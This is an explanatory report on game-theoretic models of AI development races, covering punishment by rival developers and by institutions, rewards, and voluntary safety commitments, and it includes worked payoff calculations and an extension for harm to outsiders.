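# Sanctioning unsafe behaviour in AI races: punishment by rivals, punishment by institutions, and commitments made in advance

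## Why AI developers cut corners, and who could punish them

An AI race is a competition among AI developers in which the first to reach some goal gains much more than the others. Safe development means taking precautions such as testing a system before release, studying how people might misuse it, and holding it back when the tests go badly. These precautions take time and money, which an unsafe developer skips them to spend on getting ahead. Sanctions are one way to make skipping them less attractive. Rival developers or an institution such as a regulator can impose sanctions, and developers can also agree to them in advance.

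A developer can care about safety and still cut corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at the AI company OpenAI, explain why in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each prefers first place to second and second to third. If one of them moves money from safety to speed, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to do the same. Once they all have, the ranking is roughly where it started, but every system is riskier. Each company may well have preferred the industry as it was. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which all would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting.

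Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability law and customers already make a drug company bear much of the cost of an unsafe product, while the same pressures on AI companies looked weaker. They also admit that their argument depends on there being a real advantage to being first. Latecomers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and where that outweighs the head start, companies have less to gain from speed and therefore from cutting corners on safety.

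*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of the problem. Each team chooses its level of precautions, the team with the highest capability minus precautions finishes first, and disaster is more likely the fewer precautions that team took. In this model, the danger generally rises with more teams, more enmity between them and, less obviously, more knowledge of one another's capabilities.

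Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and he called for slower progress in what AI models can do. Anthropic promised to take the first step of his plan alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The next step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, requires rivals to act together. The obstacle, according to the economists Fudenberg and Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is that every company may fear its competitors would keep racing while it held back.

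How much a sanction has to do depends on whether that fear is the only problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that decide whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all economically relevant work. For some values of the prize and the danger, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, and either will pause if it trusts the other to. For other values, racing is the only stable outcome. A developer in the first situation mostly needs assurance about its rivals. In the second, assurance is not enough, and something has to make racing less attractive.

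### The public goods game

Much of the laboratory evidence on punishment comes from a simpler situation than a race. In a public goods game each player gains by keeping money back, though all do better if everyone contributes. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version that many later researchers and teachers have adopted. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide, at the same moment and anonymously, how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put in nothing. Giamattei and Llavador (2020), in *Public goods game*, a guide to running the experiment in a classroom, explain the figure: the project multiplies contributions by 1.6 and splits the result four ways. So

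income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contribution.

| Who contributes all 20 tokens | Each contributor's income | Each free-rider's income | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three of four | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Nobody | – | 20 | 80 |

A player who puts a token into the project gets back only 0.4 of a token. Keeping all 20 tokens therefore leaves a player 12 tokens better off than contributing them, whatever the other three do. Players who care only about their own money should all contribute nothing and finish with 20 each, even though they would finish with 32 each if everyone contributed everything.

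When the game is applied to AI, contributing represents taking precautions, and the project's return represents what every developer gains from an industry with fewer accidents. The analogy is loose, because the game has no finish line and nobody wins a market by keeping tokens. The harm is also distributed differently. A free-rider in the game takes the same amount from each of the other players, whereas Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that the risk in an AI race falls more on individual developers and users than on everyone collectively. In their model, a developer that skips precautions risks losing its own winnings. Laboratory results about punishment apply to AI only to the extent that these differences don't matter.

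### Punishment by rivals and by institutions

Fehr and Gächter added a second stage to the game, in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them punishment points. One point cost the punisher one token and removed a tenth of the target's income for that round. Further points cost progressively more, up to a total of 30 tokens for ten points.

Peer punishment is a sanction that one competitor or group member imposes on another at some loss to itself. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts give an AI example in which teams slow down a team that ignores safety rules by refusing to share knowledge with it. Institutional punishment comes from a body set up for the purpose, such as a regulator that fines a developer or bans the release of a model. When group members pay for that body in advance, researchers call it pool punishment.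 Developers might, for instance, fund a joint auditor with the power to shut an offender out of shared tools. Some sanctions combine the two. A company that reports a rival's misconduct has to gather evidence and makes an enemy of the rival, and the regulator then decides on the fine.

A sanction's effect-to-cost ratio is the amount the punished party loses for each unit the punisher gives up. A lone free-rider in Fehr and Gächter's game holds 44 tokens, so the first punishment point against that player destroys 4.4 tokens and costs the punisher 1. In their 2020 model, Han and colleagues measure both effect and cost in speed, and the punisher slows itself down to slow its rival. Refusing to collaborate probably has a modest ratio, because the refuser also loses access to what the partner knew. A ban on release probably has a high ratio, because the regulator has to carry out an investigation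 but the developer can lose most of the income from a product.

Punishing free-riders also contributes to the common good, and players can leave it to others. Suppose the three contributors in the table each give the free-rider one point. The free-rider loses 30 per cent and ends with 30.8 tokens, less than the 32 that contributing would have earned, while each punisher ends with 23. If one contributor leaves the punishing to the other two, that player keeps 24 tokens and the free-rider ends with 35.2, more than contributing would have earned. Behaving well while leaving punishment to others is called second-order free-riding. In AI, it would look like a developer that follows every precaution but never reports a rival, because reporting is unpleasant and somebody else may do it. An institution does not remove the problem, since someone has to fund it.

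People also punish those who cooperate, which is called antisocial punishment. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, documented it in public goods experiments with 16 groups of participants around the world. An AI equivalent would be hurried developers excluding a cautious one from a joint project because its testing makes theirs look inadequate. Developers in a race also have a motive that is absent from the experiments, because slowing down any rival, safe or unsafe, improves their own position. Han and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2020 paper when they mention cyber-attacks on competitors, but they restrict their model to safe developers who punish unsafe ones.

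### Four things called commitment

Writers on AI governance use the word "commitment" for at least four arrangements, which work through different incentives.

A bare pledge is a promise with no penalty for breaking it. One example is the White House accord that the heads of six technology companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties or means of enforcement, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported. Such a pledge can matter only if customers, employees or voters hold the company to it.

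A pre-commitment is a promise that a developer makes before choosing how to act, with a penalty for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an AI race in which developers can make such promises. A developer that promises safe conduct and then skips precautions is taking "dishonest" risks, and faces punishment from either the partner that kept its word or an outside institution. Risk-taking by a developer that declined to promise is called "honest" and goes unpunished.

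A conditional commitment binds a developer only if enough others make or keep it too. This addresses the fear of being the only one to slow down, because a developer that signs loses nothing if its rivals refuse. An agreement can include such a condition, a penalty for violations, or both. The 2021 model by Han and colleagues includes both, and its agreement holds only if all parties accept it.

A threat deters only if the target believes that the punisher will carry it out, and punishing after the damage is done leaves the punisher worse off. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player who cares only about money would never pay to punish a stranger, so a free-rider who expected such players would have nothing to fear. Fehr and Gächter thought anger made the threat credible. For a regulator, a law that fixes the fine beforehand and leaves no discretion might do the same. Fudenberg and Koh study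 two unregulated firms and show how the prospect of both racing later can give each a reason to hold back now. Carrying out that threat would also hurt the firm that made it, because racing raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

### When a sanction deters

For a developer that weighs only expected gains and losses, a sanction works when

chance of detection × penalty > gain from unsafe conduct.

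In the public goods game, a player gains 12 tokens by free-riding. To deter this, a referee who catches every free-rider must set the fine above 12 tokens, and one who catches half of them must set it above 24. A referee who catches one in four would need a fine above 48 tokens, but a lone free-rider has only 44. If the referee can take no more than a player holds, as under Fehr and Gächter's rules, no fine will deter free-riding unless the referee catches more than about 27 per cent of cases.

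Companies face a similar ceiling. Askell and colleagues observe that a firm may give too little weight to catastrophic harms when its ability to pay caps what it can lose. Timing matters too, since a developer fined after winning the race can weigh the fine against the whole prize. The race model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a simple sanction in which an unsafe developer runs some risk of exposure each round and, if exposed, loses that round's income. In one example, the market yields 4 units a round, while the final prize of 10,000, spread over 100 rounds, is worth 100 units a round. Even the certain loss of a round's income would barely reduce the reward for finishing first.

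The chance of detection is the hardest term in the inequality for outsiders to control, because developers can see their own unreleased systems and others mostly cannot. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slow and careful development is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment. A longer delay makes breaking away more attractive, because the firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Secrecy in that case both lowers the chance of timely detection and raises the gain from unsafe conduct. Amodei's resident evaluators would raise the chance that someone notices unsafe conduct, though their presence carries no fine.

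The gain from cutting corners in a race depends on what rivals do, whereas the gain from free-riding in the public goods game is always 12 tokens. A developer deciding whether to skip a month of testing has to guess whether its rivals are skipping theirs. The same fine may be large enough to deter it if it expects them to be careful, but too small if it doesn't.

### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical models can show which combinations of prize, risk, speed and penalty lead developers to act safely, and where a penalty does harm by the model's own measure. They cannot show whether those combinations describe real companies. Laboratory experiments test the models' assumptions about behaviour, such as whether people will pay to punish when they gain nothing by it, or will bind themselves when they don't have to. But the players are individuals with a few tokens at stake, and their situation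 is very different from that of a company with a board and investors.

Some recent experiments simulate the race as a game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how language models and people play a two-player version. Against a safe rival, a player earns 1.0 in a round by playing safe and 2.4 by playing unsafe. The winner of the race takes 100, but unsafe rounds add to a private risk. Games like this can show how players respond to a large prize and a growing danger, though a language model's choices are mainly evidence about language models and apply to company directors only by analogy.

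The histories of other industries and of treaties show full-scale sanctions, with lawyers, lobbying and money involved, but the cases differ in so many other ways that it is hard to attribute any result to the sanction alone. Only the conduct of AI companies and their regulators provides direct evidence about the parties in the race. That record shows what the companies have promised, who can penalise them and whether anyone has, but it covers only a few years.

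## Models of an AI race in which unsafe developers are always punished

Researchers need to model what a developer in an AI race gains by cutting corners before they can show how a sanction changes that gain. Han and colleagues set out such a model in *To regulate or not*, and they and others have since used it to study punishment, rewards and regulation.

### The race and its payoffs

Two teams race, and in each round a team either follows or skips safety precautions. A safe team pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1. Each round the teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds. A safe team needs W rounds to finish and an unsafe team needs W/s. The first to finish takes a prize B, and teams that finish together split it.

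A team that skips precautions in every round has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. A team that skips them in half the rounds runs half that risk. In the basic model the disaster has no effect on anyone else, so a slower rival does not inherit the prize if the winner loses it.

Suppose that s = 1.5, b = 4, c = 1, W = 100, B = 10,000 and p_r = 0.6, and that each team is either always safe or always unsafe. The average payoffs per round are then:

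| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe team earns | 61 | 30.8 |

When both teams are safe, each earns 51 a round: 50 from half the prize, plus 2 from half the market, minus 1 for safety precautions. When both are unsafe, they finish in about 67 rounds, so half the prize is worth 75 a round to each. The market share brings that to 77, but they keep it only four times in ten, so each earns 30.8 on average. When only one team is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round, and 2.4 from the market. It also keeps its winnings only four times in ten, so it earns about 61 on average. The safe team gets 1.6 from the market and pays 1 for precautions, so it earns 0.6.

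Behaviour spreads by imitation. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers, in which one developer at a time compares its payoff with another's and may copy it:

probability of copying = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)).

The number β sets how strongly imitation depends on success. When two developers' payoffs differ by 60, roughly the gap in the mixed race above, the poorer developer copies the richer one about 65 per cent of the time if β is 0.01 and almost always if β is 0.1. Developers also occasionally switch at random, so no behaviour disappears for good.

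Whether safe or unsafe development becomes common depends on which more easily takes over a population of the other. In a large population, this is the risk-dominant behaviour, meaning the one that earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. In the table, safe development earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, an average of 25.8. Unsafe development earns 61 and 30.8, an average of 45.9. Unsafe development therefore spreads, and everybody ends up with 30.8 instead of the 51 they would earn if all were safe.

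### Three zones of risk

If the prize is large enough, the market income and the safety cost hardly matter, and two short calculations describe the whole model. All-safe development is better for the developers together when

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W, which gives p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe development is risk-dominant when what it wins against the two kinds of rival exceeds what unsafe development wins:

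B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W), which gives p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5 the boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78.

| Probability of disaster | Better for all developers | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.33 to 0.78 (the dilemma zone) | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |

According to Han and colleagues, a regulator has a reason to intervene only in the dilemma zone, a middle range of risk. When the risk is higher, developers are already careful because they are in so much danger themselves. When it is lower, they take risks, which is the right choice by the model's measure.

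The dilemma zone contains two different problems, divided at p_r = 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer does better by staying safe if its rival is certain to be safe, so assurance about the rival might be enough. Below 0.67, assurance isn't enough, because a developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does.

Han and colleagues found that as the number of teams grows beyond two, the upper boundary rises until the zone of voluntary safety disappears, because a single unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. For five teams, the same calculation puts the boundary at about 0.94.

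Both boundaries stay where they were if developers start safe and then copy their rival's previous move, although this kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in many repeated games. After one round the unsafe team is half a step ahead. Both teams then move at the same speed, so the team that retaliates still loses the prize.

All this assumes that the finish is near. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so market income determines which strategy earns more, and losing a round's income when caught becomes a serious penalty. Suppose half of all unsafe rounds are detected and p_r is 0.2. Two unsafe teams would earn 1.2 a round each and two safe teams 1.0, but an unsafe team facing a safe one would earn 0.96 while its rival earned 1.8. Safe development therefore takes over, even though both teams would earn more if both were unsafe. This reverses the model's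 dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would raise the developers' welfare. A regulator would therefore have to know whether the race was short or long. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* (2021), a summary of this work for a wider audience, Han, Santos and colleagues expected that AI able to do everything humans do would take a very long time to develop, which seemed a more natural view in 2021 than it does now.

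### Punishment by the rival

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments*, Han and colleagues add a third kind of team, which always plays safe and punishes any rival that was unsafe in the previous round. Punishment lowers the offender's speed by s_β and the punisher's own speed by s_α. The effect stays constant while the offence continues.

The simplest case is equal slowing, with s_α = s_β and both smaller than s. The offender runs the first round at full speed and the rest at s − s_α, so it finishes after

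r = (W − s_α)/(s − s_α) rounds.

It still wins, but the prize is now worth B/r a round to it, where an unpunished offender would get sB/W. Punishers who meet each other split the prize as any safe teams do. Punishing is therefore risk-dominant over unsafe development when

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × (sB/2W + B/r), which gives p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

With s = 1.5 and W = 100, slowing both teams by 0.5 lowers the upper boundary from 0.78 to about 0.72. Slowing both by 1 lowers it to about 0.60. The punisher then stops, while the offender moves half a step per round and needs 198 rounds to finish instead of 67. If both slow by 1.5 or more, neither team finishes, the boundary falls to 0.33, and the dilemma zone disappears.

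When a safe team punishes an unsafe rival by slowing both teams equally, the rival loses far more payoff, because the safe team has already lost the race and has only its small market income left to give up. At p_r = 0.6, slowing both teams by 1 reduces the punisher's payoff from 0.6 a round to about −1 and the offender's from 61 to about 22, a loss about 25 times as large. In the public goods game, punishment at the same one-to-one rate would reduce the punisher's payoff as much as the free-rider's. Han and colleagues remark on this contrast with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment has to be highly cost-efficient to promote cooperation.

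The result depends on how the model values time. The punished offender still collects all 10,000, but the delay lowers its payoff because payoffs are averaged per round. That is reasonable for a company that is quickly spending its investors' money. But a developer that expected the winner to dominate the market permanently might not much mind finishing late, provided it still finished first. To deter that developer, a sanction would have to change who wins. It is also hard to picture a company halting its own work to slow a rival, and reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate would rarely slow either side that much.

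Second-order free-riding also limits the benefit. When every team is safe there is nobody to punish, so safe teams that would never punish do as well as those that would, and can become common by chance. Unsafe teams can then invade, punishers displace them, and the cycle starts again. With p_r = 0.75 and both teams slowed by 1, Han and colleagues found that the simulated population was unsafe 34 per cent of the time, although 0.75 is well above the new boundary.

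### Over-regulation

If p_r is only 0.25, two unsafe teams earn 57.75 a round each and two safe teams still earn 51, so by the model's measure the developers should take the risk. Punishment still stops them if it is strong and slows the punisher only a little, but not if it is weak. *Voluntary safety commitments* includes a case in which punishment cuts the punisher's speed by 0.3, to 0.7, and the offender's by 1, to 0.5, so the punisher overtakes and wins the whole prize. Punishers spread, and everyone's income settles at 51, about 12 per cent below what an all-unsafe population would earn. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

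The same paper replaces the punishing rival with an institution that slows every unsafe team by s_β. No competitor gives up anything to punish another, so none can free-ride on others' punishment. The results are otherwise much the same. A strong sanction suppresses unsafe development in the dilemma zone and also below it, where the model counts such development as beneficial. A weaker sanction, which slows unsafe teams by 0.5 instead of 1, does less harm below the dilemma zone but also less good within it. The simulations probably overstate the advantages of institutional punishment over punishment by rivals, because the modelled institution catches every offender and needs no budget, unlike a real regulator.

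An ideal regulator would punish only in the dilemma zone. This requires knowing both the speed gained by skipping precautions and the probability of disaster, which are usually unknown for a new technology. Han and colleagues connect this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, David Collingridge's 1980 argument that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, by which time it is hard to control. They propose letting developers choose beforehand whether to bind themselves.

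### Rewards instead of punishment

A safe team could also help other safe teams, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments* the rewarding team gives up s_α of its own speed to add s_β to the speed of a safe partner. Han and colleagues derive the condition under which rewarding is risk-dominant over unsafe development:

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s).

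If helping slows the helper as much as it speeds up the recipient, the boundary stays at 0.78. Unlike punishment, rewards have to be efficient to work. At p_r = 0.75 with both speed changes equal to 1, the population was unsafe 90 per cent of the time with rewards and 34 per cent with punishment.

The order reverses, with rewards working better than punishment, when intervening sets a team back a lot but has a much larger effect on its target. With s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, development was unsafe 16 per cent of the time under rewards and 26 per cent under punishment. When β was raised from 0.01 to 0.1, so that imitation followed success more closely, unsafe development fell to zero under rewards and rose to 72 per cent under punishment. Punishment probably did so badly there because unsafe teams quickly replaced the safe teams that never punished, while punishers could replace those same safe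 teams only by chance.

Rewarders rarely become common. They displace unsafe teams but then lose out to ordinary safe teams, which always do better because they accept help without giving any. Rewards therefore do not over-regulate. When risk is low, unsafe teams displace the ordinary safe teams in turn, and the population ends up taking the risks that are worth taking in the model. If teams can either reward or punish, rewarders disappear and the outcome is much like that of punishment alone.

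Han and colleagues conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, while strong sanctions may do more when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products. The advice about rewards has a limitation when applied to AI. In this model, rewards make careful developers faster, and finishing faster is purely a gain because a safe team never has a disaster. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is dangerous even when developed carefully, or that society needs time to prepare for it, would not count the extra speed as a benefit.

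### When some developers matter more than others

In the models so far, any developer is equally likely to meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed up to about a thousand simulated developers on networks, where each raced against and copied only its neighbours. On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results barely changed. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most developers have few, unsafe development became much rarer in the dilemma zone but did not disappear. The hubs tended to develop safely.

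They then turned some developers into "zealots", who stay safe whatever happens, starting with the best-connected developers, the hubs. At p_r = 0.5, in the dilemma zone, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the others. At p_r = 0.1, where risk-taking is preferable in the model, it reduced unsafe development much less, so a regulator unsure of the risk could start with the hubs and do little damage if the risk turned out to be low. But in very long races, converting only the largest hub, 0.1 per cent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even where risk-taking is preferable.

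Any case this makes for concentrating sanctions on a few leading companies depends on hubs earning more simply because they run more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, as if every link had a cost, the advantage of unequal networks almost vanished. The leading edge of AI also has few developers, and most of them compete directly with one another, so it is closer to the fully connected population, in which network structure makes no difference, than to a thousand firms clustered around hubs. The result may apply better to the many smaller companies that build on the leaders' systems and imitate their practices.

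### If outsiders are harmed too

The zones depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If skipping precautions tripled a team's speed, the lower boundary would be 0.67, and unsafe development would count as better for all developers even when it ended in disaster nearly two times in three. That is a strange standard for deciding whether a regulator has been too strict, though it may be a fair one for a gamble with one's own money.

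In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues tested a case where the other teams in the race share the setback, and found the same boundaries for short races. But these teams are all competing for the prize, and the calculation leaves out effects on the public. The risk is also private in the 2026 game in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

It is easy to add outsiders to the model of Han and colleagues, and the calculation that follows is an extension of theirs, not a result from their papers. Let each unsafe team's disaster cost outsiders e times a safe team's share of the prize, with both averaged per round. In the running example a safe team's share is 50 a round. Measured in those shares, an all-safe race is worth 1 per team. An all-unsafe race is worth s per team if no disaster happens, and −e if one does. Safe development is then better for everyone, outsiders included, when

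1 > (1 − p_r) × s − p_r × e, which gives p_r > (s − 1)/(s + e).

When e = 0, this is the old boundary, 1 − 1/s. When s = 1.5 and e = 1.5, the harm to outsiders from a disaster is 75 a round, equal to the prize money the unsafe team loses, and the boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17. The upper boundary stays at 0.78, because developers in the model copy whatever earns them the most, and harm to other people does not reduce their earnings. The dilemma zone therefore widens from 0.33–0.78 to 0.17–0.78.

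Counting outsiders' losses reverses the conclusion from the earlier example of over-regulation. At p_r = 0.25, two unsafe teams earned 57.75 each and two safe teams earned 51 each. Subtracting outsiders' expected losses of 18.75 per team reduces the unsafe figure to 39, which is below 51, so the punishment that seemed to stifle useful innovation makes people better off overall.

Outsiders may also gain from getting new technology sooner, which would raise the boundary. If they gain as much as the teams do from a successful finish and lose as much as before from a disaster, the boundary is 0.22, still below the original 0.33. If they instead lost ten times as much as the team in a disaster and gained nothing from a successful finish, the boundary would be 0.03, and a regulator that punished every unsafe developer would suppress very little beneficial risk-taking.

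## Models in which developers can commit to safety beforehand

In *Voluntary safety commitments* (preprint 2021, journal publication 2022), Han and colleagues look for a sanction that works even when nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. In their model, two teams can agree before the race to take precautions in every round. Only a team that breaks the agreement faces punishment, either from its partner or from an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations.

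### Five strategies

Each developer in the simulated population follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | Promises safety? | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient committer | Yes | Safe, never punishes | Unsafe |
| Punishing committer | Yes | Safe, punishes a partner that cheats | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Unsigned safe team | No | – | Safe |

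Both kinds of committer take precautions only if their partner has promised to do the same. Otherwise they skip precautions like everyone else. Lenient committers are second-order free-riders, because they leave the punishing to others. When an institution does the punishing, the model has no punishing committers, leaving four strategies.

### Why commitment spreads

Take the same race as before, and suppose that making an agreement costs nothing. The average payoffs per round are:

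| Pairing | What both teams do | Each earns if p_r = 0.6 | Each earns if p_r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest committers | Safe | 51 | 51 |
| Committer and refuser | Unsafe | 30.8 | 61.6 |
| Two refusers | Unsafe | 30.8 | 61.6 |

When the probability of disaster is 0.6, a lone committer among refusers earns 30.8, the same as they do. Once there are two committers, they earn 51 when they meet each other, and others start to copy them. Ordinary safe teams have much more trouble spreading at first, because a safe team earns only 0.6 against an unsafe rival. When the probability of disaster is 0.2, racing earns more than keeping an agreement, so refusing to commit spreads instead.

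Commitment pays when

51 > 77 × (1 − p_r), which gives p_r > 0.34.

With a very large prize, this becomes p_r > 1 − 1/s, the lower boundary of the dilemma zone. The two boundaries coincide because a team that refuses to commit always ends up in a race where both sides are unsafe. Each team therefore decides by comparing an all-safe race with an all-unsafe one, and the same comparison determines what is best for the developers together.

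Committers punish refusers by racing against them. At p_r = 0.6, a refuser's payoff would be about 61 against a partner that stayed safe, but it is 30.8 because the committer races too. Racing also raises the committer's own payoff from 0.6 to 30.8, so a refuser has good reason to expect this punishment.

That result depends on each team bearing only its own risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that share the danger, so a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to win. A company that responded to a rival's refusal by racing would then add to a risk it also faced.

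The scheme also does not remove the need to know the risk. In the simulation, developers copy whoever has done well over many races, and because the payoffs reflect the risk, they never have to estimate p_r. A company deciding whether to sign an agreement about a new and possibly disastrous technology may have only one race to learn from, so it would have to guess the risk much as a regulator would.

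### Cheats and their punishers

Racing against refusers does not deter cheats, who sign the agreement and then race anyway. At p_r = 0.6, a cheat earns about 61 against a lenient committer, compared with 51 if it honoured the agreement. Without punishment, cheats would therefore replace lenient committers, and the agreements would fail to prevent racing.

Han and colleagues compare two versions of punishment by the partner. The cheat loses 1 unit of speed in both, while the punisher loses 0.3 units in one and 1 unit in the other. In both versions, refusers were the most common at low risk, committers who punish were the most common in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe teams that had not signed were the most common in the upper part and beyond. Above a risk of about 0.67, a team surrounded by safe rivals gains nothing by cutting corners, so safety can last without any agreement.

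Development in the dilemma zone was safer when punishing a cheat did the punisher little harm. When it did the punisher more harm, some cheats survived, probably because they could still win the race. At p_r = 0.6, a cheat earns about 22 a round in that case, but loses the race and earns less than 1 when the punisher suffers little harm.

Punishment that slows the punisher only slightly causes over-regulation at low risk, while punishment that slows the punisher a lot leaves unsafe development in the dilemma zone. The option to commit reduced both problems. At p_r = 0.6, it lowered the frequency of unsafe development for most combinations of the punisher's and the punished developer's speed losses. The results also held when Han and colleagues made imitation ten times more or less sensitive to success.

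Punishment by an institution produced similar outcomes. As in the model without agreements, slowing offenders by 0.5 instead of 1 prevented less unsafe development in the dilemma zone. A developer that cheats and moves at 1.5 loses its whole lead when slowed by 0.5, but one that reaches 3 by skipping precautions still moves at 2.5 and easily beats its honest partner. The sanction therefore has to grow with the speed a developer gains by cheating.

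*Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development* (Han, Santos and colleagues) shows the same advantage over unconditional punishment across a range of speeds and risks. In this model, who can be punished matters more than who does the punishing. But punishment by partners and by institutions probably gives such similar results because both notice every breach in the model.

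### When breaches are hidden

Suppose instead that when a team breaks its promise, its partner either finds out after the first round or never does. A team with an honest partner then does better by keeping its promise if the chance of discovery is above a threshold, which the model's payoffs determine.

| Probability of disaster | Cheap punishment | Costly punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17% | 25% |
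| 0.4 | 45% | 69% |

Agreements need better monitoring when the risk of disaster is lower, because a developer that cheats is then more likely to avoid disaster and keep the prize. Both rows are inside the dilemma zone.

A partner may also be a poor judge of whether a breach has occurred. When punishing does the punisher little harm, a team that punishes a cheating partner overtakes it and earns more than 70 a round, compared with 51 if both teams keep their promises. The team therefore profits from a partner's breach and would profit just as much from inventing one. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, argues that prior agreements remove the problem of antisocial punishment, since only those who promised to cooperate can be punished for not doing so, but this works only if nobody can falsely claim a breach. An institution with no stake in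 the race has less reason to make false accusations, though the simulations do not include this advantage over peer punishment.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes deals between pairs of AI companies and says that cheating is easier to notice when there are few developers. But each pair still has to set up its deal and check compliance, and five companies make ten pairs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development agreed between two countries, and it also includes a cost for verifying promises about safety research. This extra cost can be small if the inspectors who check the pause can also check the safety research.

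### Getting developers to join

Inspectors and the institution that employs them need funding, which committed developers could provide out of what they gain by not racing. That gain is 20.2 per team per round at p_r = 0.6, but only 4.8 at p_r = 0.4. Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to later research.

Han's 2021 model of participation and compliance deals with these costs more directly, though in a simpler setting with no race. A cooperator gives up 1 and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Before playing, each player decides whether to join an agreement to cooperate. If both join, they split a joining cost, ε, which helps maintain the institution. The institution also has a budget of u per player, which it spends either on rewarding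 those who keep the agreement or on punishing those who break it.

Players can join or not, and can cooperate or defect both with and without an agreement, which makes eight strategies. The successful one is to join, cooperate if the other player joins too, and defect otherwise, much like the committers in the race. To do better than defecting strategies, it needs a budget above 1, the cost of cooperating, and a joining cost that is low enough:

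- with punishment, ε < 2;
- with rewards, ε < 2 + 2u.

With a budget of 2 per player, people will join an agreement at a cost of up to 6 under rewards but only up to 2 under punishment. Two cooperators earn 2 more in total than two defectors, and punishment adds nothing to that gain, so it cannot attract people when joining costs more than 2. It also cannot be applied to those who stay out. Rewards make it more profitable to join and keep the agreement. In Han's simulations, rewards led to more cooperation than punishment in most cases, except when the budget and the joining cost were both low.

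The comparison is less favourable to rewards in practice. Han assumes that a unit of budget changes a player's income by the same amount whether it is spent on rewards or punishment, but a regulator may spend little to impose a large fine. Han acknowledges that an institution also spends little on punishment once everyone complies, whereas rewards then become expensive.

Han also tried spending part of the budget on everyone willing to join. When the budget was large enough, this increased cooperation, more so with punishment than with rewards. Costlier agreements needed a larger share of the budget spent this way. If the share was too large, too little remained for enforcement, and players began to join and then defect.

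Payments for signing can also attract players who later withdraw. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) lets players leave the game after committing, for a small guaranteed income. More players committed, but most of them then left, and cooperation almost disappeared as soon as commitments cost anything. A reward of about 0.75 per player, paid only to those who committed and then cooperated, made cooperation widespread. When the reward also went to those who left, some players committed just to collect it and leave. Rewarding both groups could still make players better off overall when the income from leaving was high and the reward budget was small. An AI company might sign a safety agreement, accept a subsidy for it and then drop the project it covered.

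Joining an agreement may not always be worthwhile. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) studies problems where players need to coordinate their choices. It reports that agreements raised average income for some payoffs but left it unchanged or lowered it for others.

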